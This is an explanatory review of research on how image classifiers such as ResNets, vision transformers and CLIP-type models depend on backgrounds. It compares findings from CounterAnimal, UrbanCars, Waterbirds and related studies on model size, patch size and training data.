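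Larger networks coped better with noise in general, and transformers gained more from size than ResNets did. In the tests that replaced the whole background with white or a texture, a larger network may therefore lose less accuracy simply because it copes better with unnatural pictures. This problem affects the BG-gap less, since Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand contain the same kind of pasted object.

Moayeri and colleagues report that differences in RFS came mainly from model design and training. RFS was lower in transformers that divided the image into larger patches and in ResNets after adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause errors. The adversarial training result surprised the researchers because earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds to greater vulnerability to such alterations.

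Two families of transformer, ViT and DeiT, differ mainly in their training, but the DeiTs had a much lower RFS. The ViTs were trained on a larger version of ImageNet, while the DeiTs were trained on the standard version with heavy augmentation. The researchers suggest that the augmentation may have made the DeiTs more sensitive to backgrounds, but the ViTs' extra training images could also explain the difference.

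Adding noise to a background is a different test from changing the scenery, because noise damages the background without replacing it with one that suggests another class. A network could therefore have a low RFS because noise disrupts it wherever it appears, even if it has learned few associations between scenes and labels. The type of object also mattered. In pictures of ships, noise in the background often did more damage than noise on the object, across models of similar size. A method that shows which areas most influence a model's answer often highlighted water and coastline in these pictures.

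## Models pretrained on web-scale data

CLIP and similar models learn from hundreds of millions or billions of captioned web images. These images show far more combinations of object and background than ImageNet does. People can use the models for a new classification task without further training. A model used this way can't learn the skewed backgrounds of a small dataset such as Waterbirds, but it may have learned similar correlations from the web.

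### Contrastive training and zero-shot classification

A CLIP-type model has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and captions into embeddings of the same length. At each training step, the model receives a batch of $N$ images with their captions. Let $u_i$ be the embedding of image $i$ and $t_j$ that of caption $j$, both scaled to length 1. The loss for matching images to captions is

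$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{u_i\cdot t_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar captions. CLIP adds the same loss for matching captions to images. Training moves each image towards its own caption and away from the others in the batch, hence the name "contrastive".

This loss doesn't distinguish an object from its surroundings, and captions often mention both. One ImageNet photograph of a drake is titled "Reflected Duck" on Flickr, and its tags include "lake", "water" and "bird". Even if a caption mentions only the duck, the model may be able to match it to the image using the lake alone when the other captions in the batch are about kitchens and cars.

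Zero-shot classification turns the two encoders into a classifier:

1. Someone writes a description of each class, such as "a photo of a duck".
2. The text encoder turns each description into an embedding.
3. The image encoder does the same for the image.
4. The classifier chooses the class whose description has the highest cosine similarity to the image.

The descriptions replace labelled training images, so their wording is part of the classifier.

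Training models on web-scale data is expensive, so most studies compare models that others have released. Larger models are often newer, trained on better data, and designed to divide images into smaller patches. The amount and quality of data are also linked, because filtering improves a dataset by discarding part of it. A simple comparison of large and small models therefore can't show which of these differences matters.

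### The early case for varied training data

The first CLIP models did unusually well on unfamiliar images. Most ImageNet-trained networks lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of ImageNet's test set, but CLIP models lost only about 6. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, looked for the cause. More accurate networks usually do better on unfamiliar images too, so they measured effective robustness, which is the accuracy beyond what a model's ImageNet accuracy predicts:

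$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\bigl(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\bigr)$$

Here $\beta$ is a curve fitted to ordinary ImageNet-trained networks.

To test whether captions were the cause of CLIP's robustness, the researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training photographs. They trained a CLIP-type model on these photographs and their text, and an ordinary classifier on the same photographs and their class labels. The two models had about the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP.

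Another experiment used a more varied set of about 15 million Flickr photographs. One network learned from the images alone, by matching altered copies of the same image. The researchers then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose text named exactly one ImageNet class. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the unfamiliar test sets. A CLIP-type model trained on all the images and captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%, so language added little.

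Contrastive training on ImageNet images alone gave almost no effective robustness. Earlier work had shown that randomly discarding training images lowers accuracy but not effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the variety of the training images was the main cause. Captions helped indirectly, by letting researchers use varied images that nobody had sorted into classes.

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reports that models did almost as well after researchers removed the training images that resembled the test sets more closely than ImageNet's images did. This suggests that near-copies of the test images in the web data were not the main reason for the models' performance.

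This evidence is only indirect for backgrounds. The test sets included sketches, artistic renderings and ObjectNet, all of which change more than the background. Researchers had also designed these tests for ImageNet-trained networks, so the tests could miss correlations found only in web data.

### CounterAnimal

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built CounterAnimal to find such correlations in natural photographs:

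1. They downloaded 300–800 recent photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations. The animals' names came from ImageNet.
2. They removed damaged or mislabelled photographs and those in which the animal was small or largely hidden.
3. They labelled the background of each remaining photograph, using 14 categories such as snow, grass and sky.
4. They classified the photographs with one CLIP model, choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They kept the animals for which accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds.

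For each animal, the background with the highest accuracy became the "common" group and the one with the lowest accuracy became the "uncommon" group. The dataset has 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 common and 5,926 uncommon photographs. These are some results for the model used in step 4:

| Animal | Common background | Accuracy | Uncommon background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Snow | 97.6% | Grass | 70.9% |
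| Flamingo | Water | 79.7% | Sky | 55.5% |
| Vulture | Sky | 87.8% | Tree | 41.8% |
| Dung beetle | Earth | 56.9% | Hand | 17.0% |

The names of the groups are slightly misleading because the researchers chose the groups by accuracy, not by counting backgrounds in web data. The animals may also look different in the two groups. For example, a vulture in the sky has its wings spread, while one in a tree usually has them folded.

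Choosing backgrounds by one model's errors also exaggerates that model's gap between common and uncommon backgrounds. The model used to choose them lost 30.2 points, the most of the 21 CLIP models in the main results. Wang and colleagues therefore left out its architecture and training data when they compared the effects of model size and data.

The table shows some of the other models. ViT-B, L, H and bigG are vision transformers in order of increasing size, and the number after the slash is the width of a patch in pixels. LAION-2B contains about two billion loosely filtered image–caption pairs, while DataComp-1B and DFN-2B are more carefully filtered. The last column is the error rate on uncommon backgrounds divided by the error rate on common ones, calculated from the two accuracies.

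| Model | Training data | Common | Uncommon | Gap | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 points | 1.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 points | 1.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 points | 1.9 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 points | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 points | 1.9 |
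| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 points | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 points | 2.1 |

Among models trained on the same data, larger ones generally had smaller gaps. Training ViT-L/14 on five times as much LAION data reduced the gap by only 1.6 points. Training it on DataComp-1B, which has about half as many image-text pairs as LAION-2B, reduced the gap much further. Wang and colleagues suggest that a larger dataset can contain the same biases as a smaller one.

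Larger models made fewer errors on uncommon backgrounds, but their errors on common backgrounds fell by at least as large a proportion. Even for the largest model, an error was nearly twice as likely on an uncommon background as on a common one. The same applies to the models trained on better data.

ImageNet-trained networks had smaller gaps than CLIP models of similar accuracy, so CLIP's advantage on the older tests doesn't extend to every kind of background. This doesn't show that ImageNet-trained networks rely less on backgrounds in general, because Wang and colleagues deliberately chose photographs that exposed CLIP's weaknesses. Researchers still use the dataset. *SwordBench* (2026), for instance, trains on the common photographs and tests on the uncommon ones.

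### How much of the gap comes from the background

In a test of one CLIP model, removing the background from both groups closed less than half of the gap on CounterAnimal, which suggests that the background is not its only cause. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, used a program to outline the objects in each picture. They replaced everything outside the chosen outline with grey, cropped the picture to the object and classified the result with a ViT-L/14 model. The gap fell from 15.0 points to 8.5.

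They also tried AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes the outline as an extra input. Its gap fell only from 17.0 points to 15.2, but this is weaker evidence because AlphaCLIP still receives the background and may use it.

Rubinstein and colleagues estimate that the common photographs are about 8–10 points easier for reasons other than the background. Their program used the correct label, which would not be available in practice, to choose among several outlines. However, the remaining gap was almost the same, 8.8 points, when the program used the confidence of several classifiers instead. Cropping also enlarges the animal, so if animals in the uncommon group tend to be smaller, some of the 6.5-point reduction may come from the enlargement.

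Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, attribute even less of the gap to the background. Their method groups an image's patches into clusters by embedding similarity. It then stops the model from using each cluster in turn and measures how much the similarity to the predicted class falls. They count an error as background-driven if the clusters that matter most are mainly in the background.

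A ViT-B/16 CLIP model misclassified 32.1% of the common photographs and 46.6% of the uncommon ones. Only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors, respectively, were background-driven, or about 2.0% and 3.4% of all the photographs in each group. By this measure, background-driven errors account for about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. In most of its errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

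The method probably misses some of the background's influence. A jaguar's spots raise the scores for both "jaguar" and "cheetah", so most of the score for "cheetah" comes from the animal. Grassland behind it could still add enough to put "cheetah" ahead, and the method would count the error as a confusion of similar animals. Removing the background tests its influence more directly, so the 6.5-point reduction is the better estimate, although it comes from a different model.

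### A comparison of 194 models

Sarridis and colleagues compared 194 models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. The models came from 16 families and were trained on 24 datasets of 13 million to 12.8 billion image-text pairs. They tested each model zero-shot on ImageNet, on the CelebA portraits and on UrbanCars, where both the background and a second object can mislead the classifier.

They used Spearman correlations, which compare rankings. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and a value near 0 means neither helps predict the other.

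| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of patches per image | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

On UrbanCars, parameter count hardly predicted worst-group accuracy, and ImageNet accuracy was also a poor predictor. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%.

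These correlations mix the effects of many differences between models. Sarridis and colleagues therefore also found 11 sets of models that differed only in size, which gave 26 comparisons of a larger model with a smaller one. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of them, by 2.6 points on average. On the worst group of UrbanCars, it did better in 12 and worse in 13, with an average loss of 4.2 points. Some of the sets changed erratically from one size to the next:

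| Family and training data | UrbanCars worst group, smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0%, 78.4% |
| CLIPA, DataComp-1B | 52.8%, 79.2%, 58.4% |
| SigLIP 2, WebLI-10B | 82.4%, 34.4%, 50.4% |

Most of the scores are multiples of 0.8 points, as they would be if each group had 125 test images. A score near 50% would then have a standard error of about 4.5 points. This error is too small to explain changes of 20 points or more, but an average loss of 4.2 points is weak evidence of a real decline when individual comparisons vary so much.

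The loss also comes from the nine of the 26 comparisons that involve SigLIP or SigLIP 2 models, all trained on WebLI-10B. In those nine, the larger model lost 14.9 points on average, while in the other 17 it gained 1.5. Increasing size therefore can't be relied on to help the worst group, though these results don't show that it generally harms it.

### The amount and quality of training data

Sarridis and colleagues found that training data predicted worst-group accuracy better than size did. Their most striking comparison is between DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset, and the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B. Models trained on the curated data averaged 78.7% on the worst group of UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for the others. The researchers attribute this gap of about 25 points to curation alone, but their averages for other datasets make that doubtful:

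| Training data | Selection | ImageNet | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFNDR-2B | Curated | 78.4% | 78.7% |
| DFN-2B | Curated | 79.9% | 62.8% |
| LAION-2B | Loosely filtered | 71.8% | 62.2% |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | Unfiltered | 75.0% | 54.1% |
| MetaCLIP2-2.5B | Curated | 77.4% | 49.7% |
| DataComp-1B | Filtered | 77.3% | 62.0% |
| CommonPool-1B | Unfiltered | 54.0% | 62.0% |

DataComp-1B is a filtered counterpart of CommonPool-1B. Models trained on it did much better on ImageNet than those trained on CommonPool-1B, but no better on the worst group of UrbanCars. Models trained on DFN-2B did hardly better than those trained on LAION-2B, and models trained on MetaCLIP2-2.5B did worse than those trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B. DFNDR-2B also adds training signals from other models (dataset reinforcement). This dataset comes from the same work as the MobileCLIP2 models, which had the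 highest average of any family on UrbanCars, so their design may have contributed to the gap.

The correlation with the amount of data may depend largely on the smallest datasets. Models trained on 13 million unfiltered CommonPool pairs had barely learned to recognise cars, averaging only 3.8% on ImageNet and 21.2% on the worst group of UrbanCars. The UrbanCars figure rose to 62.0% with 1 billion pairs but did not improve further with 12.8 billion, where it was 60.8%.

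Patch size had a more consistent effect. Widening the patches from 16 to 32 pixels, with nothing else changed, lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars in six of seven comparisons, with an average loss of 6.8 points. Moayeri and colleagues had also found that transformers with larger patches relied less on the object relative to the background.

### Misleading backgrounds without a second clue

Sarridis and colleagues also sorted the UrbanCars images by which clues were misleading, and calculated how accuracy in each case correlates with the number of parameters and the amount of training data:

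| What conflicts with the car | Number of parameters | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Background only | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Second object only | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.54 |

Larger models did better almost as consistently when only the background was misleading as when nothing was. The correlation between size and performance weakened mainly when the second object conflicted with the car. The overall figure of 0.05 therefore poorly summarises how size affects reliance on backgrounds. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models use context more, which helps until several parts of the context are misleading.

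The descriptions also mattered somewhat. The main test used phrases such as "a photo of a sedan car". Using 80 templates instead raised the correlation between parameter count and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 0.05 to 0.19, still far below the 0.68 for ImageNet.

### Why other tests favour larger models

In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) found that larger CLIP models were better at rejecting misleading images. They broke image embeddings down into thousands of components, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts, and estimated how much each one contributed to a class's score. They then looked for images outside the class that scored highly because of an unusually large contribution from one component. They found more than 220 failures, including cases where a spurious visual feature or text in the image misled the model, or where a class name such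 as "crane" had two meanings.

For each class, AUC is the probability that a true image scores higher than one of these distractors. It rose with model size across four models, from ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14. The models also differed in patch size, so model size may not be the only cause.

The backgrounds in COVAR, a dataset that Agarwal and colleagues created, gave a less favourable result. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 new settings. ViT-B/16 lost 23.8 points on average compared with the original photographs, but the loss ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. The researchers then made further versions, including some with smaller objects. The three LAION-2B models in their comparison differ in size but have the same patch width:

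| Model | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Errors driven by background | Same, with smaller objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 59.7% | 16.9% | 35.5% |
| ViT-H/14 | 60.2% | 16.4% | 33.8% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 61.6% | 17.8% | 32.7% |

Increasing model size hardly changed the share of errors that came from the background. Shrinking the object roughly doubled that share, as expected when the object supplies less evidence. Better data, like larger models, made little difference. The share was 15.7% for ViT-L/14 models trained on DataComp-1B or DFN-2B, about one percentage point lower than with LAION-2B.

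The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measure different things. A model that recognises objects better makes fewer errors, which narrows the accuracy gap between common and uncommon backgrounds on CounterAnimal. But if all kinds of error fall in the same proportion, the share due to the background stays the same, and so does the ratio between the error rates on the two kinds of background.

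The tasks differ too. The distractors that Dreyer and colleagues collected don't belong to the class, so a model only has to score them lower than true images. The hardest UrbanCars images contain a car, and the model has to choose between two types of car while two other clues support the wrong one. A larger model may recognise the car and both clues more clearly, so recognising the car better won't necessarily lead it to the right answer.

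### Zero-shot results on Waterbirds

Published zero-shot scores for Waterbirds vary widely, even among CLIP models. Roder and Schweighofer used CLIP and Qwen3-VL, a multimodal language model, as zero-shot baselines for AutoBackSwap. CLIP scored 31.5% on the worst group and Qwen3-VL scored 70.6%. Rubinstein and colleagues report much higher figures for CLIP, 83.6% with a ViT-L/14 and 72.9% with a ResNet-50.

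*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports accuracy for all four groups with OpenAI's CLIP:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 99.1% | 90.5% |
| Waterbird | 70.1% | 88.3% |

An unusual background lowered accuracy by 18.2 points for waterbirds and 8.6 points for landbirds. The model was also biased towards the answer "landbird", averaging 94.8% accuracy on landbirds and 79.2% on waterbirds. The worst-group accuracy of 70.1% reflects both this bias and the effect of the background. Changing the descriptions could make one answer more likely on every image, which would change the worst-group accuracy even if the model's use of the background stayed the same.

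The class names cause a further problem on this dataset, because "waterbird" and "landbird" contain the names of the backgrounds. A model may match a picture of a lake to the phrase "a photo of a waterbird" partly because of the word "water". On UrbanCars, Sarridis and colleagues avoided this by naming types of car, such as "sedan" and "pickup", instead of using "urban" and "country". For Waterbirds, one could use the names of species, such as "gull" and "mallard".

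Fang and colleagues tried more than a hundred combinations of templates and class names on ImageNet and its variants. The choice of wording substantially affected accuracy, but it improved effective robustness no more than mixing in random guesses would. Wording could therefore account for much of the range from 31.5% to 83.6%, but we can't tell how much from the scores alone, because the CLIP models may also have differed. Measuring the effect of wording would require testing one model with several sets of descriptions and reporting results for all four groups each time.

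Dreyer and colleagues found that zero-shot classification, which uses text descriptions, was less vulnerable to spurious correlations than a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image embeddings. In a test on skin lesions, a linear classifier trained on embeddings from a medical version of CLIP learned to treat a red tint as a sign that a lesion was not melanoma. Adding red to the images lowered its accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9%. Zaazou and Thomas's linear classifier on unaltered CLIP features had also learned from skewed backgrounds.

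Multimodal language models can benefit from a clearer explanation of the two classes, so Qwen3-VL's higher score doesn't show that such models rely less on backgrounds. The comparison of 194 models doesn't settle the question either, because Sarridis and colleagues left out proprietary models and tested none with more than 3.6 billion parameters. A fair test would give a multimodal model the same list of species as CLIP and change only the background.
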